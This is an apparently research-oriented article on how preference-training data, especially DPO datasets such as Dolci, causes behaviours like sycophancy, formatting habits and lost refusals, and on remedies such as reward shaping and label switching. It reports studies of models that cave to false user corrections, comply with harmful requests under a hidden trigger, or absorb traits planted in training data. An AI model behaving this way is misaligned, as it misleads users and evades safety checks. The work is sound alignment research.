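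Ordinary preference pairs can't separate empty hedges from informative ones, because the hedged and unhedged responses usually differ in content as well. A better dataset would start with factual questions whose answers the researchers know. They would sample each question many times to see how often the model gets it right, then write versions of the same answer with and without a hedge. Raters would compare the versions before and after learning whether the answer was correct. The results would fall into four cells:

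| | Rater doesn't know whether the answer is right | Rater knows |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | How often does the hedge lose? | Does it lose by more? |
| Answer is wrong | How often does the hedge lose? | Does the hedge now win? |

If raters preferred confident wrong answers to hedged ones only until they learned the answers were wrong, missed errors would be the main problem, and better fact-checking would fix many of the labels. If they still preferred the confident answers after learning the truth, they would dislike the hedged wording itself, and fact-checking wouldn't help.

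The wording of hedges should also vary with the answer. "The capital moved recently, so check a current source" tells the user what to doubt and what to do about it, while "I may be wrong" could go on any answer. Researchers could also attach the same hedges to answers at random, so that they appeared just as often but no longer tracked errors, and have participants play the scoring game with both sets. If participants scored as well with the random hedges, the original hedges were uninformative and the raters had been right to penalise them.

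## When a pattern in the data becomes a behaviour of the model

There is little direct evidence on what DPO does to hedging, so anyone who expects it to make models sound surer has to infer this from the labels. Such an inference has four premises:

1. The feature predicts the label, so responses that have it win more often than responses that don't.
2. Learning the feature lowers the DPO loss, beyond what the model can achieve by learning the other differences between the responses.
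3. What the model learns carries over to prompts outside the dataset.
4. The change is large enough, and the relevant prompts common enough, for people to encounter it in ordinary use.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, answers with a feature won 62% of the time, but length accounted for every win, so a fully trained model would gain nothing by learning the feature. A model might learn to flatter only people who ask about physics. And a flattering phrase could become ten times as common, going from one answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but few users would notice.

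### What a 57% preference could do

Suppose two answers differ only in a short piece of wording, and 57% of raters prefer the answer that has it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive how a perfectly trained policy would treat such a pair. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied the PRISM ratings.) If $q$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, then

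$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula follows from the closed-form optimum when raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the odds of the favoured wording rise by a factor of $(57/43)^{10}$, or about 17. The table shows the effect on a wording that the reference model uses in 10% of its answers.

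| Raters who prefer the wording | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | New rate | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.5 | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.2 | 20% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 57% | 17 | 65% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 60% | 58 | 87% | 2.3 | 20% |

This large change in wording barely changes the loss. On pairs that differ only in the wording, the average loss starts at 0.693 and can't fall below 0.683, because 43% of the labels favour the opposite wording. To reach that minimum, the policy has to multiply the odds of the preferred wording by 17. If it stops halfway on the logarithmic scale, it has multiplied them by about 4 and achieved three quarters of the possible reduction in loss. The incentive to learn a weak preference is therefore small, but even partial learning can noticeably change how often a phrase appears.

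The formula applies to one pair judged by many raters, but most datasets have only one label per pair. As with refusals, a 57% win rate across a dataset could average over opposite preferences on different prompts. The ideal policy would then favour the wording on some prompts and avoid it on others.

### Where real training stops

Actual models fall far short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues tested four released models, two of them trained with DPO, and found that they gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other response in only 40–42% of pairs. With perfect optimisation, the figure would typically have been 93–99%. Part of the shortfall arises because longer responses have lower total probabilities and are often the preferred ones. But even when log-probability was divided by response length, the models ranked only 53–54% of pairs correctly.

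The same team then trained three small models on HH-RLHF with DPO and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the run with Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew. But when the loss on held-out data was lowest, the trained model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

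This happens because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, by an amount $c$. The policy ranks the chosen response first only when the reward margin exceeds $\beta c$, which means a loss below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so it has little effect on further updates. With $c = 50$, the loss has to fall below 0.01.

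These results show that the factor of 17 can't be used as a forecast, but they don't show that small preferences have no effect. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a gap of 20 or 50 can easily arise between two whole responses. But for a short wording that the reference model uses one time in ten, $c$ is only 2.2, and a loss of 0.59 is low enough to reverse the order. A phrase can also go from 1% to 10% of answers without becoming the more likely choice. Park and colleagues trained a Pythia model of the same size on the same dataset, and its answers doubled in length. DPO can evidently change a model's style a great deal while leaving most of its rankings unchanged.

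### Reward models that rely on surface features

Reward models offer an easier way to check whether a small imbalance in the labels grows in training. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They count an answer as vague if it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so an answer can be vague without hedging. In one of their examples, the original answer explains that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, while the vague version lists several general benefits of exercise.

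They had a language model rewrite each response to have more of one feature, then rewrite that version without the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than a rewrite with an original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they collected 100 such pairs, and three people judged each pair.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too, and it exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. On average, an increase in a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with being preferred by people and +0.36 with being preferred by a reward model.

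In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured. A response with jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without. The jargon result fits the idea that training enlarges a modest preference in the labels. But the sample can't show that the labels caused the reward models' preference for jargon, since these models started from language models that may already have favoured it. Vagueness is harder to explain this way, because Bharadwaj and colleagues point out positive correlations in the training data only for structure and jargon.

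In the sycophancy tests, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. LLM judges chose it 75–85% of the time, so datasets labelled by such judges may reward flattery more than datasets labelled by people. None of these tests included a DPO-trained model.

### A few hundred consistent pairs

A controlled experiment can show whether an imbalance in the labels causes a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which either response contained one of the patterns they were studying, such as bold type, lists or emojis, which left about 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which only the chosen response had bold type or a list, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

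| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Approximate number | How often the reward model prefers bold type | How often it prefers a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each column shows the effect of adding only that pattern. About 100 pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and 500 created a strong one for bold type.

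The experiment shows that a model can learn a rare feature when the labels agree about it. The added pairs were all labelled the same way, and because the team had removed all other formatted responses, nothing in the data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, 500 pairs that favour bold type may sit alongside 400 that go against it, so not every feature found in 1% of a dataset will be learned.

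In the top row, the reward model preferred bold type 57.5% of the time even though its training pairs contained no formatted responses. The preference may have come from the chat model the team built the reward model on, or from something in the remaining pairs that is correlated with bold type.

The injected pairs affected DPO only through the reward models that ranked its training responses. The size of the increase in bold type and lists described earlier depended on the reward model. For example, training with the one trained on extra bold pairs produced more bold type. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses after each round and the reward model ranks them. After one round on about 20,000 pairs, the model used formatting about as much as one trained on 60,000 pairs in a single pass, and later rounds increased it further.

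### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla and colleagues directly tested whether patterns in a preference dataset predict how DPO changes a model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of their Llama 3.1 8B SFT model and grouped the autoencoder's features into clusters, each covering a recognisable topic or style. To predict how DPO would change each cluster's activity, they calculated how much more active it was in Dolci's chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained the model with DPO, had the versions from before and after training answer prompts from Dolci, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed.

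Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For specific kinds of prompt, $R^2$ fell to 0.58. These groups often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, so a pattern may be too rare to change the model, and the measurements are probably noisier as well.

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is strong evidence that DPO picks up features roughly in proportion to how much the labels favour them. It doesn't measure how large the changes were, because the fit would be just as good if every change were a tenth of its predicted size. It is also weak evidence about new prompts, since the test prompts came from Dolci. Some of the agreement could come from length, because more features can appear in a longer response.

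Another of the team's experiments gives more evidence about new prompts. They planted traits in the training data, including formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to show the trait, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they created pairs in which only the chosen response showed it. All the traits became more common on two sets of test prompts unrelated to the planted examples, and goblins turned up in half of the answers on one set. Since both training stages contained the trait, we can't tell how much DPO contributed. The researchers used both stages because they think that if the SFT model almost never shows a behaviour, DPO can hardly teach it without damaging the model's other abilities. The formula for the ideal policy supports this view, since it multiplies the odds in the reference model, so a behaviour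 whose odds start close to zero tends to stay rare.

Naturally occurring patterns don't always spread so widely. The Dolci pairs that reward flattery on physics prompts made the model praise users more on new physics prompts of the same kind, written by the researchers. The model's score on general sycophancy benchmarks, which was already high before DPO, barely changed.

### Tracing a loss of refusals to particular pairs

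If some pairs cause a behaviour, a model trained without them should show less of it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested this on OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that the SFT model had refused, under a condition that looks harmless and that standard safety tests would miss. On 120 prompts chosen to meet this condition, the DPO model gave a harmful answer 7.63% of the time, while the SFT model almost never did.

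To find the responsible pairs, they ran both responses in each pair through the SFT model, averaged its internal numbers over each response, and subtracted the average for the rejected response from the average for the chosen one. The result, $v_d$, represents the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They made a similar vector for the unwanted behaviour, $v_b$, by subtracting the SFT model's refusals from the DPO model's harmful answers on 150 other prompts. They then scored each pair by how closely the two directions match:

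$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\|v_b\|\,\|v_d\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the pair pushes the model exactly towards the behaviour, and −1 means exactly away from it. In the highest-scoring pairs, the request was harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs; GPT-4o had graded responses from 20 models, and the highest-graded one became the chosen response.

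The researchers removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT model. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after each change, and after the same changes to random pairs.

| Pairs changed, out of 378,341 | Top-ranked, removed | Random, removed | Top-ranked, labels switched | Random, labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.78% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
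| 12,000 | 3.30% | 8.18% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 6.67% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the rate by 63%, while removing random pairs made little difference. This is good causal evidence that those pairs contributed to the behaviour. Switching their labels cut the rate by 78%, but that figure is harder to interpret, because switching 30,000 random labels also cut it by 35%. Wrong labels on 8% of the pairs weaken everything that DPO teaches, including the unwanted compliance. Accuracy on grade-school maths also fell by about 4 points, whichever labels the researchers switched. At 12,000 pairs, switching random labels cut the rate more than switching the top-ranked ones, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

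Much of the harmful behaviour came from a small part of the data. An LLM judge ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. Removing the top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 3.48%. Some of the 20 source models also contributed more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. Removing all the data from four of these models lowered the rate to as little as 1.17%, depending on the ranking method used to identify them.

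### Sycophancy from pairs that don't show it

The same method failed on a different behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. They then told each model, in 11 ways, that it was wrong, and counted how often it changed its answer. Olmo 3 7B changed its answer 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO on Dolci Instruct DPO.

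Yet almost nothing in the data appears to teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn. A search of these found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and none of the chosen responses gives in to a false correction. The labels also favour accuracy over agreement on two measures. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, and when only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

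The source of the responses mattered much more. In half of the dataset, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The table's first results column covers challenges stating only that the answer is wrong. The last column covers six more challenges that name a particular wrong answer.

| Model | Training pairs | Changes its answer when challenged | Changes it when the user names a wrong answer |
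|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | None (SFT model) | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Full Dolci Instruct DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | LLM-judged half only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Chosen from Qwen3 32B, rejected from 0.6B | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | The same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B | None (SFT model) | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Official Tulu 3 mixture | 7.0% | 61.2% |
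| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 prompts, chosen from Qwen3 32B, rejected from 0.6B | 27.0% | 59.7% |

In the Tulu 3 rows, DPO on the official responses made the model less likely to give in to a bare challenge, but DPO on the two Qwen models' responses to the same prompts made it more than twice as likely to do so. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. Both trained models were therefore more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B. DPO apparently magnified the difference between the two generators, as one would expect from the ratio in its ideal solution. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised Olmo's rate to only 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from preferred and dispreferred responses raised it at least as much as DPO did.

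Blank and colleagues propose that the ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates predicts how sycophantic the trained model becomes. The logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation across their model pairs. But stronger models tended to be more sycophantic, and the individual pairs don't all support the same explanation. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet training with the 14B model's responses as chosen and the 4B model's as rejected raised Olmo's rate to 24.5%, while reversing the roles lowered it to 6.6%. The generators' relative strength predicted this outcome better than their sycophancy did. But with two OLMo 2 models as generators, using the larger, less sycophantic model's responses as chosen kept the rate at 11.9%, while using the smaller model's raised it to 17.9%.

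DPO changed how the models responded to a bare challenge, but the last column doesn't show a general rise in sycophancy. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo's SFT model already gave in nearly every time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. The model that gave in to only 0.6% of bare challenges was hardly resistant to pressure, since it gave in 81.7% of the time when the user supplied an alternative. The Tulu 3 model trained on Qwen responses gave in to named answers less often than before. The narrowness of the change may also explain why Yang and colleagues found an increase of only 3.3 points for the same Olmo model, using a test in which the user argues for a different answer.

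The filtering method that Xiao and Aranguri had used on refusals did not reduce the sycophancy, even when it removed up to 60,000 pairs, as we would expect if nearly every pair contributed a little. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen half of the data gave a rate of 14.3%, rising to 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000. That half has 125,000 pairs, so even if the filter had taken all 60,000 from it, the remaining 65,000 would have been enough to produce most of the effect.

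These runs used $\beta = 5$, so the factor of 17 doesn't apply to them. In the ordinary loss, that setting would multiply the odds by only 1.06 for a 57% preference. But developers normally use values this high with length-normalised DPO, where a $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect on two 400-token responses as 0.0125 in the ordinary loss, and so restrains the policy very little.

### How the findings fit together

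The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they looked at behaviours that appear in the data in different ways.

| Behaviour | What the pairs contain | What happened without the suspect pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Bold type and lists are more common in chosen responses | A reward model still preferred bold type slightly |
| Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 | Some chosen responses comply where the rejected ones refuse | The behaviour fell by 63% |
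| Questionable fan fiction | A small group of pairs favours it, and SFT data has many more examples | DPO still increased it somewhat |
| Giving in to a bare challenge | Almost no examples | No reduction |

Filtering works best when a limited set of pairs clearly rewards the behaviour and the rest of the data doesn't. It works poorly when the model already learned the behaviour during SFT, or when two generators differ so consistently that any large sample of pairs contains the difference.

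The sycophancy result also shows that the four premises describe only one way that data can change behaviour. DPO can change a feature that neither appears in the pairs nor predicts their labels. Training makes the model more like one generator and less like the other, and traits that the prompts never elicit can change along with the ones they do. An audit that counts agreement in Dolci would have found nothing wrong. The prediction method with an $R^2$ of 0.9 could also easily have missed the problem, because its test prompts came from the same dataset and almost none of them include a user disputing a correct answer.

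Another possible explanation would restore the premises. Six of the 11 bare challenges tell the model to correct itself, try again or admit the mistake. Dolci's chosen responses come mostly from stronger models, which are generally better at following instructions. If DPO taught the model to follow instructions more readily, it might also follow an instruction to correct an answer that was right. The pairs would then favour a visible feature, instruction-following, and the researchers would have searched for the wrong one. They could test this by comparing the challenges that contain an instruction with those that only express doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and by balancing the pairs for instruction-following before training.

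### From test prompts to ordinary use

Even a well-established change in a model may rarely affect its users. A change in formatting can appear in answers to almost any prompt, but the loss of refusals in OLMo 2 depends on a particular kind of request. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a request, a harmful response rate of 7.63% would mean about 8 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations. Any one user would rarely see such an answer, but the rate still matters for a widely used model, especially if people who want harmful answers learn what triggers them.

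The test for sycophancy under a bare challenge differs from normal use because the models had to reply to the challenge with a single letter. They couldn't explain why they stood by an answer or concede part of the user's point, as they could in a normal conversation. The effect did persist through the next stage of training, in which Olmo 3 learned from problems with checkable answers. The rate was 31.6% before that stage and 33.0% after it.

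## Changing what the data teaches

Suppose a developer finds that responses opening with "you're right" are more likely to be the chosen ones in a preference dataset. In 1,000 of its pairs, only one of the two responses opens with the phrase.

| The user is | Pairs | Response with "you're right" wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 700 | 490 | 70% |
| wrong | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| all pairs | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |

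The labels reasonably favour agreement when the user is right, but they also favour it when the user is wrong. The developer wants a model that agrees with users who are right and corrects those who are wrong. Several things could change:

| What changes | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Labels | Switches the labels on the 180 pairs in which the phrase won although the user was wrong |
| Pairs | Removes those pairs, or adds new ones in which a response with the phrase loses |
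| Prompt | Adds an instruction to agree with the user, during training only |
| Internal activations | Pushes the model's internal numbers towards agreement, during training only |
| Reward | Subtracts a penalty for the phrase from the reward |

Encouraging agreement during training may look like a mistake, but it can leave the model with less reason to learn agreement from the labels.

### Switching labels

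If the developer switches the 180 labels, the phrase still wins 70% of the time when the user is right but never wins when the user is wrong. Overall it wins 490 of the 1,000 pairs. As with refusals, this near-even total doesn't show that the labels now teach the model to distinguish between the two cases.

Removing the 180 pairs has a weaker effect than switching their labels, because removal only takes away wins, while switching also adds losses. After removal, the phrase would win 490 of the remaining 820 pairs, or 60%. But switching assumes that the losing response was the better one. If that response was bad for some other reason, the switched label trains the model to write it.

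Voters in the Chatbot Arena data had penalised refusals. Movva and colleagues took the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, made the refusal the chosen response, and retrained their reward model. With 1,000 labels switched, the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changes in its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction-following, were within the margin of error.

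The safety score ended well above the 25% expected from guessing. Random label errors could have moved it towards 25%, but not that far above it, so the choice of pairs evidently mattered. Still, the reward model picked the wrong response on more than half of the safety questions, and the experiment did not include a DPO-trained model.

Switching more labels also wouldn't necessarily help further. Responses lower in the feature's range are milder, and some are probably replies to harmless requests, so switching their labels could teach over-refusal. A developer would need to check the relabelled data with a test such as XSTest and a general safety score.

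### Adding counterfactual pairs

A developer can also keep the existing labels and add pairs in which the response with an unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested in reward models. They found training pairs in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response and left the chosen one unchanged. For "you're right", this would produce pairs in which a plain answer beats an agreeable one. Adding 340 such pairs to the example would lower the phrase's win rate to 50% (670 of 1,340 pairs).

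They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them. For lists and jargon, they also added some ordinary Arena pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points. A fall in the last column means the reward models agreed with people more often.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
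| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell mainly on vagueness and jargon, the only features for which the fall was statistically clear. Training on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. It reduced the reward models' preference for longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the human figure of 33.7%, but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

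For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though a change this small could be due to chance. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Training on the new pairs, which penalised flattery, moved the models further from human judgments. The method lowers the preference for a feature whether or not that preference was too high, so a developer should measure it first.

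Another weakness of these pairs is that the chosen response was already preferred to the rejected one before the rewrite. A model can often rank the new pair correctly from the original difference in quality, so it has little to learn from the added feature. A pair made from the same response with and without "you're right" would isolate the phrase, because everything else would cancel in the DPO loss.

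### Pairs that favour disagreement

The rewriting method also doesn't account for whether the user is right. If the rejected response in every added pair says "you're right", the model may learn not to agree with users even when they are correct. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, avoided this by building pairs from trivia questions in which the user states a right or wrong answer and asks whether it is correct. The chosen response agrees if the answer is right, and disagrees and corrects it if it is wrong. The rejected response does the opposite.

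Pandey trained two small models with DPO on 1,000 of these pairs. On questions held out from training, Mistral 7B's sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2%, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's rate fell from 52% to 28%. The preferred response agreed with the user in half of the pairs overall, yet the models learned to agree less with mistaken users.

As a control, Pandey trained the same models on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected responses randomly shuffled. The paper uses this control to check for changes inside the models and doesn't report its sycophancy rates. Random labels seem unlikely to cause a fall from 28% to 2%, but without those rates we can't say how much of the effect came from the preference for disagreement.

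The internal check used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Pandey trained it to detect when a user's stated answer was wrong, then tested whether it could tell false statements from true ones.

| Model | Probe AUC before DPO | After pairs favouring disagreement | After shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

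The probe worked about as well after DPO as before. Training apparently changed the models' replies to mistaken users but left the internal signal of an error mostly intact. Pandey found evidence of such a signal in twelve open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. This partly addresses the worry that a model might learn to agree in general because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones. At least on trivia, many models seem to have the information they need to learn when to agree.

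The result may be narrow because the held-out questions used the same wording as the training prompts. Every conversation also had a single turn, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would stand by a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rates also don't show whether the models became more likely to contradict users who were right, which the balanced pairs were supposed to prevent.

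### Explaining a feature away during training

The remaining methods keep the pairs and their labels but change how the model learns from them. Bhalla and colleagues describe these methods as ways of "explaining away" a feature. DPO trains the policy to say "you're right" more often because doing so helps it predict the labels. If something else already accounts for the link between the phrase and the labels, saying the phrase more often improves the policy's predictions less.

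In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction such as "Tell the user they are right" to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. The instruction makes responses that agree with the user more likely, so the model can associate agreement with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. The method works only if the model makes that association.

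Activation steering has the same aim but acts inside the network. Researchers find a direction for the trait by comparing the model's average activations on responses with and without it, much as Xiao and Aranguri did for harmful compliance. Pushing the model along the agreement direction during training makes "you're right" more likely before its weights have changed, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. The developer stops pushing when training ends.

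Reward shaping changes the reward directly. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted feature, the new reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The length penalty is a special case in which $s$ is the number of tokens. The same derivation gives the DPO margin

$$m = \beta(\rho_c - \rho_r) + \lambda(s_c - s_r)$$

where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ are again the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

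Let $s$ be 1 if a response contains "you're right" and 0 otherwise. Before training, a pair in which the phrase won has a margin of $\lambda$ and therefore a weight of $\sigma(-\lambda)$. A pair in which it lost has a weight of $\sigma(\lambda)$. The table gives the weighted wins minus the weighted losses, which is how strongly the 1,000 pairs push the model towards the phrase at the start of training.

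| Penalty λ | Push when the user is right | Push when the user is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | +140 | +30 | +170 |
| 0.71 | +21 | −21 | 0 |
| 1 | −22 | −39 | −61 |

A penalty of 0.71, the logarithm of 670/330, exactly cancels the overall preference for the phrase. The difference between the two kinds of pair remains, so the model still gets a small push towards agreeing with users who are right and away from agreeing with users who are wrong. A penalty of 1 pushes the model away from agreement even when the user is right.

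Developers can also filter individual tokens, leaving "you're right" out of the loss while training on the rest of the response. This removes the opener's part of the log-ratio. But in the rice example, the model could still learn to switch its answer from China to India without using the phrase.

Bhalla and colleagues first tried these methods on the traits they had planted in Llama 3.1 8B's training data, including conflict avoidance. Inoculation prompting, activation steering and reward shaping all substantially reduced the traits. Token filtering suited the habit of mentioning goblins, which is easy to locate in the text, but was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which are hard to trace to particular words. The researchers knew exactly which traits they had planted, whereas the unwanted patterns in Dolci were already there.

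### Results on Dolci

*Formatting.* DPO on Dolci made the same Llama model use more bold type, tables, emojis, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and searched the model's answers for all five. They reported how far each rate had returned to its level after SFT:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate with the remedy}}{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate after SFT}}$$

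If bold type appeared in 20% of answers after SFT, 60% after ordinary DPO and 30% with the remedy, recovery would be 75%. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery. They brought formatting close to SFT rates with little loss on OLMES, a set of general-ability benchmarks. Results varied considerably with the tool used to detect the formatting.

This comparison measured changes in formatting that the researchers had not targeted. When they targeted bold type, for example, they averaged the changes in tables, emojis and the rest. The high recovery therefore shows that the methods can make a model's style plainer overall, which is different from removing one habit and keeping the others.

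A remedy for lost refusals has to make the model refuse harmful requests again without refusing harmless ones more often. Across four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that did this fairly consistently, and it kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added.

One reason may be that filtering can only remove pairs from the data. If the remaining pairs provide little signal about refusing harmful requests, the model won't learn to refuse them more often than it did after SFT. Reward shaping with the sign of the penalty reversed adds a bonus for refusals, and a larger bonus can make the model refuse more than the labels alone would. By increasing the bonus, the researchers could directly control the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and general accuracy.

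Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve results, and the team left it out of the full comparison. Activation steering worked poorly when they steered the model towards refusal on the chosen responses. After this training, the same steering had less effect on the model's refusals, perhaps because the weights had changed to counteract it. Steering on the rejected responses, which were sometimes refusals, worked better.

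*Sycophancy.* Scores on general sycophancy benchmarks, already high after SFT, hardly changed. Stronger reward shaping brought them back to roughly the SFT level, and a very large penalty reduced accuracy without lowering sycophancy further. On the physics prompts where Dolci rewards flattery, the best remedy lowered the average amount of praise, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Of the four prompt-specific behaviours the team tried to reduce, only invented links to outside resources fell by a statistically reliable amount.

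This may be because the penalty enters the margin formula through $s_c - s_r$. If both responses in a pair are about equally sycophantic, the difference is near zero and even a large $\lambda$ has little effect. Bhalla and colleagues found few pairs in Dolci that clearly involved sycophancy outside the physics cluster, but every pair Pandey built contrasted an agreeing response with a disagreeing one. The two results are compatible, but they come from different models and tests, and nobody has added pairs like Pandey's to Dolci to see whether models trained on it become less sycophantic.

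Reward shaping can work even when a trait is uncommon in the labels. The team made a model more playful by rewarding a clear internal direction for playfulness on every pair. By an LLM judge's ratings, playfulness increased steadily with the size of the reward, while general ability fell about in proportion. Sycophancy may be harder to shape because it depends on the user's claim as well as the response.

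### When one remedy changes several features

The main obstacle in these experiments is that features are correlated. Bold type, tables and emojis often appear in the same responses, so a probe trained to detect bold type may partly detect formatting in general. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to a response with bold type and 0.6 to one with a table but no bold type. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the probe's score then penalises the second response by $0.6\lambda$, even though the penalty was meant to reduce only bold type.

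Bhalla and colleagues saw this with every method. Token filtering based on linear probes reduced every kind of formatting they measured, whichever one they targeted. SAE features were more selective but less effective, because an SAE tends to split a broad idea into narrow parts. If one feature detects bold type in Markdown and another detects it in LaTeX, penalising only one doesn't stop the other from increasing.

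Whether the side effects matter depends on what the developer wants. Using fewer tables may help if the model's answers are generally cluttered, but a user comparing five phone plans probably needs a table.

Penalizing agreement has a more serious side effect. In the example, the response with "you're right" won more often when the user was right, so a penalty on the phrase mostly affects pairs where agreement was appropriate. A penalty of 1 pushed the model away from agreeing with anyone. To avoid this, $s$ could be 1 only when a response agrees with a false claim, but that requires reliably judging the claim as well as detecting the phrase. Similarly, a probe for sycophancy may also respond to a kind tone, so a penalty based on it may make the model's corrections harsher.

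For future methods, Bhalla and colleagues propose taking account of how features are related. Bold type is one part of formatting, and deference to a false claim is one part of agreement. A developer could estimate how much of the bold-type score general formatting predicts, subtract that amount, and penalise only what is left:

$$s_{\text{specific}} = s_{\text{bold}} - (a + b\, s_{\text{formatting}})$$

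Here $a$ and $b$ come from an ordinary regression across responses. The subtraction would help only if the dataset contains some responses with bold type but little other formatting, and some with other formatting but little bold type. Otherwise the two scores carry nearly the same information, and the subtraction leaves little to penalise. The team has not tested this proposal.

### Who decides what counts as an artefact

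Even with a perfectly selective method, someone has to choose which feature to change. Movva and colleagues considered votes against appropriate refusals misaligned and switched those labels to match their own judgment. Many developers would do the same, but it overrides the preferences people stated, and it affects more than training. When the team recalculated the Arena leaderboard with the switched labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, though neither model had changed.

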